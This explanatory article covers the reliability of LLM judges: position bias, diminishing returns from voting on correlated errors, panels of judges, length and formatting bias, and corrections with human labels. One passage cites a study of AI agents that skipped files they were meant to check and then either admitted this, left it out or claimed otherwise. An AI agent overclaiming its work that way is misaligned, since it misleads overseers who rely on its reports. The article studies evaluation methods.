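Even when a judge scores a single answer, the order of the score options in the rubric can affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open-weight judges on rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5, rearranging the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each slot. An unbiased judge would choose each slot 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the first slot 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first slot more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

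Reversing the list is not enough to cancel these effects. With five options, a score of 3 stays in the middle in both orders, while 1 and 5 appear only at the ends. The paper instead uses a balanced permutation, which consists of the five rotations of the list (12345, 23451, 34512 and so on) and the five rotations of the reversed list. Across these ten prompts, each score appears exactly twice in every slot, so a constant preference for any slot helps all five scores equally.

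The paper then compared three ways to use ten calls per item on two datasets with human ratings. Scores averaged over the balanced orders correlated better with the human ratings than scores from repeating the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. The other four showed no clear difference. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten balanced ones, with no clear difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. Random orders are therefore usually enough to reduce the bias, though exact balance is useful for measuring it.

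Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten balanced orders, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that gain.

Averaging across different orders probably beats repeated calls partly because the scores vary, though the paper treats the advantage as the effect of removing bias. The judges ran at a temperature of zero, so ten repeats produced nearly the same score and averaging them had little effect. Different orders produce different whole-number scores, and their average gives a finer scale. The paper attributes a gain in its own temperature test to averaging scores that vary. At higher temperatures, the correlation of Qwen3.5-9B with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 without any drop in position bias.

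The choice of order can still change which answer wins. When several models answered the same prompt, switching from the usual order to the balanced average changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only break ties, since four answers given whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often tie for first place.

Changing the prompt's wording helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the estimated position effect by only 1%, while adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

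Varying the score options also does not correct for the order of the criteria. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, their order changed a criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. An evaluator can vary the order of the criteria too, or avoid the problem by asking about one criterion at a time.

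## Why do more samples soon stop helping?

With repeated calls, the majority vote on each item settles on the verdict the judge usually gives, right or wrong. Once most items have settled, more votes change little, and accuracy approaches the share of items on which the judge's usual verdict is correct. Evaluators who compare whole systems can reduce the error further by using the same number of calls on more questions or on other judges.

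### Where voting leads

Let p be the chance that one call is right on a particular item. As the number of votes grows, the share of right votes on that item approaches p. The majority verdict therefore becomes almost certainly right if p is above one half, and almost certainly wrong if p is below one half. For a whole set of items, Liu gives the limit as

accuracy with unlimited votes = share of items with p above ½ + half the share with p exactly ½

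*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes the same result in terms of bias and variance. Taking the most frequent answer removes the variance whether that answer is right or wrong, but when it is wrong, more samples only make it look more certain.

Some items need many more votes than others. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, it needs 3 votes if p is 90%, about 65 if p is 60%, and about 270 if p is 55%. The first few votes therefore settle the items on which the judge was already fairly consistent, while the close ones need far more calls than most evaluators would pay for.

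Suppose a benchmark has three types of item. On 60% of the items the judge is nearly always right, on 20% it is right slightly more often than not, and on 20% it is usually wrong:

| Type of item | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 101 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (60% of items) | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close (20%) | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% | 97.9% | 100% |
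| Misjudged (20%) | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 0% |
| All items | 75.0% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.6% | 79.6% | 80% |

Three votes raise overall accuracy by 1.8 points. Accuracy then stays almost level up to nine votes, because the losses on the misjudged items cancel the gains on the others. If the misjudged items were more common, accuracy would fall, as it did for one of the judges Peng and colleagues tested.

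Even without knowing the correct answers, an evaluator can calculate the most that voting could change a judge's accuracy. Voting changes accuracy only where the majority differs from the single verdict, so accuracy can rise or fall by at most the share of such items. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent had not looked at every file it was supposed to check, and decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Over eight calls on identical input, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Replacing single verdicts with the eight-vote majority could therefore change this judge's accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points on average. In Yagubyan's tests on closely matched answers, a single verdict matched the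 majority of 50 only 86.6% of the time, so the limit is 13.4 points.

### Error correlation and effective votes

Two calls on the same item don't influence each other, but they tend to be right or wrong together because they share the item. The error correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is across a set of items. If a single call has an overall accuracy of a, then

ρ = (variance of p across items) / (a(1 − a))

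ρ is 0 if p is the same for every item, and 1 if the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest. In the three-type example, the variance of p is 0.069 and a is 0.75, so ρ is 0.069/(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.37.

Estimating ρ requires calling the judge twice on each item in a set with known answers. The share of items on which exactly one of the two calls is right equals 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ). In the earlier example, both calls were right on 70 of 100 items, exactly one was right on 22, and neither was right on 8, so ρ is about 0.29.

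Liu's test for whether three votes must beat one can also be written in terms of ρ. If a judge's accuracy, a, is above 50%, three votes are certain to beat one only if ρ is below 1 − 1/(2a). The judge with a ρ of 0.29 has an accuracy of 81%, which gives a threshold of 0.38, so it passes. The threshold never exceeds 0.5, even for a nearly perfect judge. When ρ is above the threshold, voting may still help, but accuracy and ρ alone cannot guarantee it.

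Correlation also reduces how much information each extra vote adds. The average of k votes has variance

(a(1 − a)/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With independent votes, the second factor would be 1. Dividing k by that factor gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ:

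| ρ | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number of votes doesn't determine how often the majority will be right. Suppose a second judge is right 98% of the time on 57% of the items and 45% of the time on the rest. It would have the same accuracy (75%) and ρ (0.37) as the judge in the three-type example. But with unlimited votes its accuracy would fall to 57%, while the other judge's would rise to 80%.

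Predictions of accuracy are much more precise for a few votes than for many. For the judge with 70, 22 and 8 items, Liu's range of possible accuracy was about 6 percentage points wide with three votes, but ran from 69% to 100% with unlimited votes.

### The July 2026 audit

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured how strongly a single judge's errors correlate. It tested four Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Each jury had up to five votes, sampled from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7. The main test set was LLMBar, with 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer is often the more attractive one. The study also used 894 pairs from PandaLM, a broader set.

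On LLMBar, the correlation ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 juries and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax juries. Five votes from a Qwen3 judge were therefore worth 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax judge were worth 1.31 to 1.37. Every correlation was above 0.5, so Liu's test could not guarantee a gain for any of the juries.

The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The total gain is eight more correct pairs out of 419, and the five-vote accuracy is still within the 95% interval for one vote (0.416 to 0.511). The judge's accuracy at a temperature of 0.1 was also 0.463. Yang and colleagues seem to have used that result as the one-vote baseline. If so, part of the gain may come from the change in temperature.

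Yang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a jury's accuracy. The first assumes that the votes are independent and that every item has the same p. The second is the beta-binomial model, which lets p vary across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its two parameters follow from the judge's accuracy and error correlation:

α = a(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − a)(1 − ρ)/ρ

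*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives these formulas from the fact that ρ equals 1/(α + β + 1) in this model. The chance that exactly j of k votes are right is then

C(k, j) × B(j + α, k − j + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistics software can compute. Adding up the values for all j greater than k/2 gives the accuracy of the majority vote.

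If a judge is right 80% of the time, five independent votes would raise its accuracy to 94%. But if the correlation between votes (ρ) is 0.7, the predicted accuracy with five votes is only 80.7%. In that case, the beta distribution of the judge's accuracy across items has parameters α = 0.34 and β = 0.09. Because both are below 1, the distribution has peaks at 0 and 1, so the judge is nearly always right on most items and nearly always wrong on most of the others.

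The beta-binomial model fitted the juries much better than the independence prediction did. Its median error was 0.008 on LLMBar and 0.004 on PandaLM, compared with 0.078 and 0.093 for the independence prediction, and its largest error was below 0.02. However, Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same juries' votes, so the close fit doesn't show that the model can forecast new juries.

Neither model predicts a gain for the smallest Qwen3 judge. It was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would lower its accuracy to 0.431, while the beta-binomial model leaves it at about 0.463. This is another reason to treat the observed rise to 0.482 as mostly chance or an effect of temperature.

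Other data show the same two peaks. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counted the correct judgments on each item in groups of LLM judgments and found that the counts clustered at the low and high ends. If the judgments had been independent, the counts would have had a single peak in between, and the error rate would have kept falling as the group grew. The actual error rate stayed about the same.

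Treating correlated votes as independent also makes results look too precise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this in simulations with a known true share of items in a category. With a ρ of 0.5, the interval calculated from majority votes contained the true share only 40% of the time. The beta-binomial model raised this to 75%, which is still not reliable.

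### Why the gains on RewardBench 2 were larger

GPT-5.4 gained 8.4 points with five samples in Lail and Markham's test on RewardBench 2, more than the 1.9 points in the audit. The two experiments differ in at least four ways.

The most important factor is probably that whole-number scores and a strict tie rule together let a judge gain just by tying less often. The juries couldn't tie, because each had an odd number of A-or-B votes. A majority vote also ignores small shifts. A fall in p from 95% to 80% would change an average but would almost never change the majority verdict.

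Temperature also matters. The juries ran at 0.7 rather than Lail and Markham's 1.0, which made their verdicts repeat more often and so raised ρ. But temperature is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Peng and colleagues' judges gained less than two points on average from yes-or-no voting at a temperature of 1, and averaging helped Lail and Markham's judge even at a temperature of zero.

The judges and tasks also differed. The smallest Qwen3 judge did slightly worse than a coin flip on LLMBar, so its usual verdict was probably wrong on more than half of the pairs, and voting can't correct those. On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers, so its errors can be split among three wrong ones, as in the math problems for which researchers first used self-consistency. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same judge, so we can't say how many points each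 contributes.

### What more questions and more judges can do

An evaluator who wants to know which of several systems is better averages over many questions, and can choose between repeating calls and adding questions or judges. Anand divides the error in a system's average score, relative to the other systems, into four terms:

error variance = σ²(system × item)/nᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/nⱼ + σ²(system × item × judge)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(noise)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

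Here nᵢ is the number of items, nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of times each judge scores the same answer.

| Term | Meaning | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| System × item | A system is better at some questions than at others | More items |
| System × judge | A judge favors some systems over others | More judges |
| System × item × judge | A judge reacts in its own way to a particular answer | More items or more judges |
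| Noise | Scores change between identical calls | More items, judges or repeated calls |

Repeated calls reduce only the last term. For a fixed total of nᵢ × nⱼ × nᵣ calls, that term is the same however the evaluator divides them up, while the other terms are smallest when there are no repeats. One call per judge per answer is therefore the best design whenever more items or judges are available. Anand's calculations found this design best at every budget examined. On MT-Bench, the best plan used 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 calls, and 108 questions and 10 judges for 1,080 calls.

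This calculation doesn't account for writing new questions and generating answers to them. It also applies only to comparing systems. Someone who needs a score for one particular answer can't average over other questions, so repeated calls are still useful in that case.

Repeated calls help only if each one returns a fresh sample. In Anand's first attempt, the service that relayed requests to the judges stored their replies, and 99.8% of the repeated measurements returned an identical stored copy. This made sampling noise appear to be zero until the response identifiers revealed the problem.

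More questions also stop helping eventually, because they don't reduce the system × judge term. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from differences between systems and not from error, with 0.8 as the conventional target. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can't exceed

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

On MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.798 for a typical judge from a group of six current models. It was 0.600 when the group also included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one of the six. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which judges count as plausible choices.

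The prompt also matters. These figures come from a generic rubric with scores from 0 to 5. Anand also tried MT-Bench's own prompt and 1-to-10 scale, with reference answers for some questions. On the same questions, this reduced the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 from 18 to 3, without any extra calls. Neither Anand's formula nor the one in CyclicJudge has a separate term for prompts, but repeated calls with the same prompt can't reduce errors that come from its wording. To reduce those errors, the evaluator would have to improve the prompt or average over several versions of it.

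Pairwise comparison raised the ceiling the most. Four judges compared each system's answers with a common baseline's in both orders, and they differed so little in which systems they favored that the ceiling was 0.986. The test had only 11 systems, but even the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.934, is above the MT-Bench ceilings for pointwise scoring. With pairwise comparison, one judge is therefore enough for a repeatable ranking if the evaluator balances the order of the answers.

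A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. On SummEval, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement with human experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the largest design.

Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a single system's score. In their formula, n is the number of questions, m the number of answers the system generates per question, and K the number of judges drawn from a panel of K_tot:

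variance = σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + (σ²(judge)/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The last term contains neither n nor m. It comes from differences in the judges' strictness and disappears only when the whole panel takes part. With one judge and one answer to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, it made up more than 94% of the variance for each of the five systems. The residual, which includes sampling noise, made up less than 3%, so averaging repeated calls could not have removed more than that. The judges ran at a temperature of zero on MT-Bench, which keeps the noise low, but Zhu and colleagues argue that a higher temperature would not change the overall pattern.

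The 94% overstates the problem for rankings, because a judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't change their order. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested rankings too. A single judge picked at random chose a different top system from the full panel about half the time, whether it scored 5 or 50 answers per question. Scoring more answers reduced the noise but didn't change each judge's preferences.

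The proposed method, CyclicJudge, rotates the judges across answers so that each scores an equal share. The judges' average differences in strictness then cancel out, and the number of calls stays the same as with one judge. Its top-ranked system differed from the panel's choice in 20% of trials with 5 calls per question and in 0.2% with 50. These figures measure only how well the method reproduces the panel's ranking, which may itself be wrong.

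### Panels of different models

Using different models reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people. The average error correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Stronger models can be even more correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench 2, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 votes. These correlations are all lower than the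 0.66 to 0.97 that Yang and colleagues measured for repeated votes from one model, although the tasks differ. Running the same model through a second provider adds little variety. When Anand tried this, the two copies disagreed about systems only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did.

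## Which biases remain after averaging, and can the samples reveal them?

A judge's preference for longer answers, for certain formatting or for text like its own remains after averaging, because it shifts the scores in the same direction on every call. The spread of the samples reveals only some of the resulting errors. To correct the rest, an evaluator needs a different prompt, a different judge or human labels.

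*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits the error in a judge's rankings into variance and bias. It treats disagreement between repeated judgments as variance and suggests that self-preference and sensitivity to order act as bias that more computation can't remove. Swapping the order of the answers can cancel sensitivity to order, but not self-preference, because it doesn't change who wrote them.

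Few experiments have measured a bias before and after averaging one judge's repeated samples. The closest evidence is about swapping the order in which a judge sees two answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with essentially the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs one answer was longer, and in others one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) while the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it prefers the other one.

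| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties changed the markdown bias scores by at most 0.06 and the length bias scores by at most 0.16. Even these changes may overstate the benefit, since the tie rule can shrink a bias score without changing what the judge prefers. The length test also had only 50 pairs, so switching one verdict from the longer answer to the shorter one changes the score by 0.04. Soumik tested nine strategies in all, including a majority vote over three calls to the same model, and reports that none consistently reduced length bias across the judges.

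### Length

The longer answers in Soumik's test averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64, and the extra words were meant to add no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. The judges could therefore detect when extra length was useful, but three of them also favored padded answers.

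Length bias is harder to identify in ordinary answers, because longer answers often do contain more. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three LLM judges and 151 people rate how verbose the answers of 25 models were. A model's average verbosity rating correlated with its average number of words per answer at 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for the people.

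A verbosity rating should partly track length, so the 0.87 is not a fault in itself. The human ratings were also noisy, with a reliability of only 0.31, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.44/√0.31, or about 0.79. Much of the gap between people and judges could therefore come from noise in the human ratings. The 0.44 is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.73.

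### The judge's own text and similar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor answers that it, or a closely related model, wrote. It is hard to measure because those answers may be better. Soumik compared answers that different models wrote to the same questions, with matching instructions on depth and style, but acknowledges that the answers could still differ in accuracy or completeness. Human verdicts on the same pairs can serve as a baseline. If people prefer the judge's own answers 55% of the time and the judge prefers them 70%, only the extra 15 points suggest self-preference.

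Using a more capable judge may not solve self-preference. Soumik cites a 2026 study by Jinming Yang and others, which found no strong correlation between a judge's capability and its self-preference.

Judges may also favor a way of responding that many models share. None of the judges in Contreras's study rated models from its own provider, which rules out self-preference in the narrow sense. The 25 models filled in a questionnaire about their own behavior. On "responsiveness", which covers how much a model adapts to the user, structures its answers and engages, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Controlling for length and formatting didn't weaken the correlation with the judges' ratings.

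One possible explanation is that models have learned a common idea of a good assistant, which people only partly share. The evidence is tentative because it comes from 25 models and a single test with a p-value of 0.042, uncorrected for the other comparisons in the study. But if the explanation is right, even a panel of judges from different companies would still have the bias.

### Style, confidence and authority

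Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred markdown. The scores average over both orders of the answers, so a position effect can't explain this preference. The judges might prefer markdown because it makes answers easier to read, so two people reviewed 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. This suggests that the four judges' preference is mostly bias, though 30 pairs is a small sample and one of the two reviewers was Soumik.

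The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing their scores were only +0.25 and 0. Headings and lists may help readers follow a technical answer, so some of the preference on technical questions may be reasonable.

Confident wording and false signs of authority can also sway a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including length and authority, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. An invented citation stays in the answer on every call, whichever position the answer is in, so neither resampling nor swapping the order of the answers removes its effect.

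A bias may not make a judge's verdicts less consistent. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) added misleading cues to software-engineering tasks and ran each judgment repeatedly. With some cues, including an appeal to authority, Qwen3-4B reached the same verdict across runs about as often as it did without them.

### Misreading the rubric

When a judge checks one answer against a rubric, there is no second answer to swap it with. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which of ten claims each of 180 short science answers contained. The researcher had built the answers from those claims, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. As a result, the answers' totals out of 10 were 0.46 points too high on average.

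One answer explained how a refrigerator works without mentioning a valve. The judge still accepted the claim that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, perhaps because the answer did say that the refrigerant expands.

Five of the 130 rubric lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, while an even spread would have given those five lines about three in total. This suggests that the judge repeatedly misread particular lines. More votes wouldn't fix that, but rewriting the lines might. However, the judge scored each answer only once, so the data can't show how many of the 85 errors would recur on a second call.

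### Agreement with itself is not accuracy

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, from September 2026, compared two small LLM judges with nine human raters on the same 300 answers. Each judge scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation of the three scores | 0.28 | 0.40 |
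| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human average | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was the more consistent but less accurate of the two. Its scores varied by a fraction of a point between calls but were almost 28 points away from the human average, so more samples would have made practically no difference. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct Llama's average but leave the correlation at 0.275, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

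Answer length did not explain the judges' disagreement with the human scores. Controlling for it changed Llama's correlation with the human scores from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364. The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human scores, so agreement between judges does not prove that they are accurate. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and half of them were 77 characters or shorter. The judges might do better on more typical answers.

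*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes a more extreme case, an early pilot in which a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores both times, for a reliability of 1.000. A program that scored answers by counting their words would also get 1.000, so the figure doesn't measure the judge's quality.

The paper recommends varying the wording of the instructions instead of repeating the same prompt. It simulated a judge that always gives the same score under one wording but shifts its scores when the wording changes. Repeating one prompt would give this judge a reliability of 1.000, while simulated studies with three wordings gave an average of 0.865. The middle 90% of those studies ranged from 0.667 to 0.988, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

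Real judges are sensitive to wording too. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and had two judges compare answers to ten questions 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 25% of the cases. Some of these may have been near ties that could have changed without the rewording, but 20 votes don't guarantee that a verdict will stay the same when the prompt is reworded. A verdict that does stay the same can still be wrong, since a judge can have the same bias under every wording.

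### Does disagreement between samples reveal errors?

A judgment may be more likely to be wrong when the judge's samples disagree. Lail and Markham tested this on RewardBench 2 and found only a weak relationship. The spread of the scores predicted errors with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.60, or 0.64 when the prompt included a specific criterion. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong judgment has a larger spread than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

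Suppose a fifth of all judgments are wrong, and the spreads of right and wrong judgments follow two bell curves of equal width. At 0.60, checking the 20% of judgments with the largest spread would catch about 29% of the errors, compared with 20% if the same number were checked at random.

Lail and Markham also tried to save money by scoring every answer with GPT-5.4 mini and using GPT-5.4 only where the smaller model's scores varied a lot. This rarely helped because the winner depends on how four answers compare, and replacing the scores of only some of them seldom changed the result. Blending the two models' scores according to the spread gave 80.2% accuracy on held-out items. Averaging eight GPT-5.4 scores cost less and gave 81.5% on the full set.

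Wang, Li and colleagues got better results by sending uncertain items to people. For each of their 80 questions, they collected three verdicts in each order and calculated the entropy of the six results:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of wins, ties or losses, and the sum runs over all three. Six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, a five-to-one split gives 0.45, and two of each result gives the maximum of 1.10. Human annotators then judged the 20% of questions with the highest entropy. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 58.7% to 71.3% with ChatGPT.

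Much of this gain comes from the human labels. The majority verdict of the three annotators also defined the correct answer, so the 16 questions they judged automatically counted as correct. GPT-4 gained 11.3 points, or nine questions, so it had been wrong on 9 of those 16. If the researchers had picked 16 questions at random, GPT-4 would have been wrong on about six, for a gain of 7.5 points. Choosing by entropy therefore corrected about three more. In the researchers' comparison, with ChatGPT as the judge, entropy did better than random selection, and entropy over both orders did better than entropy over six samples in one order.

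The method also needs several annotators. Individual annotators agreed with the majority only 71.7% of the time on average, so sending the questions to one person would have helped less.

Many errors had low entropy. GPT-4 was still wrong on 21 of the other 64 questions, or about a third. One judge in Peng and colleagues' voting test gave the wrong verdict on almost 90% of calls for the items it usually got wrong. Most of those calls agreed, so their spread would have given little sign of the errors.

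Bias can make a judge look more certain. Suppose two answers are equally good and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across calls. An unbiased judge prefers each answer half of the time, so its repeated verdicts disagree as much as possible. If the judge adds 2 points to the longer answer, it picks that answer about 98% of the time. Its verdicts now almost always agree, so there is little disagreement that might reveal the bias.

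### Changing the prompt or the judge

A better prompt can correct errors that more samples can't. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt that told the judge what to focus on, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer for mathematics. With eight samples per answer, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%. Going from one sample to eight had increased the share of items on which a wrong answer won outright, but the added sentence reduced it from 14.0% to 13.2%. But with the same sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 0.7 points overall, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3%.

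An evaluator can also ask the judge to look for bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two ways to do this with three leading models and seven kinds of bias, including invented citations, assertive wording and formatting. They either warned the judge about a particular bias in advance or had it review its first verdict for signs of that bias. The review improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points, and the warnings also helped consistently. Both methods require the evaluator to know which bias to look for. Warnings also don't work for every bias. In the experiments described earlier, telling judges to ignore the order of answers or rubric options did little.

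A prompt that reduces one bias can increase another. When Soumik required step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A prompt that combined reasoning, a rubric and order swapping raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its preference for markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. An evaluator who cares about a particular bias has to measure it directly, because overall accuracy can improve even when that bias does not.

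For style bias, Soumik recommends a simpler solution, which is to put all answers into the same format before the judge sees them. This removes the difference that triggers the bias, but it isn't suitable when the evaluator also wants to assess formatting.

Another option is to use a stronger judge. In tests by Yang and colleagues, stronger judges were less biased, but some bias remained. A measure of how much padding swayed the verdicts fell from 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge to about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges.

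Averaging several different judges helps most when their biases point in different directions. In Soumik's data, the five judges' average length score is +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44, partly because two of the judges slightly preferred shorter answers. The average preference for markdown is still +0.53 because all five judges prefer it.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured how adding judges affects ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell steadily as groups grew from one model to five, and adding the second model reduced it the most. Groups of three that could include the same model more than once, with different prompts or scales, did worse than groups of three different models.

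### Correcting a result with human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates and correct the overall result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does this for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge will on average accept a share

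p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The judge in the first section's example accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 660 of a system's 1,000 answers, the corrected share is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.36/0.6 = 60%, so the raw result of 66% is 6 points too high.

The corrected figure is less biased but also less certain, because the error rates are estimates too. If they come from m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers that people have labeled, and the judge marks n answers in total, the variance is approximately

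[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 100 labeled answers of each kind, the corrected 95% interval in the example is about 60% ± 10 points. The uncorrected interval, 66% ± 3 points, is narrower but would exclude a true value of 60%. Having the judge mark an unlimited number of answers would narrow the corrected interval only to about ± 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

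In this example, the evaluator would do better without the judge. If people labeled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system and the evaluator reported the share that were correct, the interval would be about ± 7 points. The correction is more precise than human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. When half the answers are correct and q₀ and q₁ are equal, both must be above about 85%.

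GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark, but none of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough. The correction still removed most of the bias there. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the labeled sample, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

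The labeled sample can have a different share of correct answers from the test, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both, and a systematic bias can make them differ. Suppose systems X and Y each answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both systems, but it accepts 30% of X's wrong answers and 50% of Y's because Y's are longer. It then accepts 66% of X's answers and 74% of Y's. Correcting both with X's error rates gives 60% for X and 73% for Y, which widens Y's false lead from 8 points to 13. Comparing systems this way therefore requires separate labels and error rates for each system, or at least for long and short answers.

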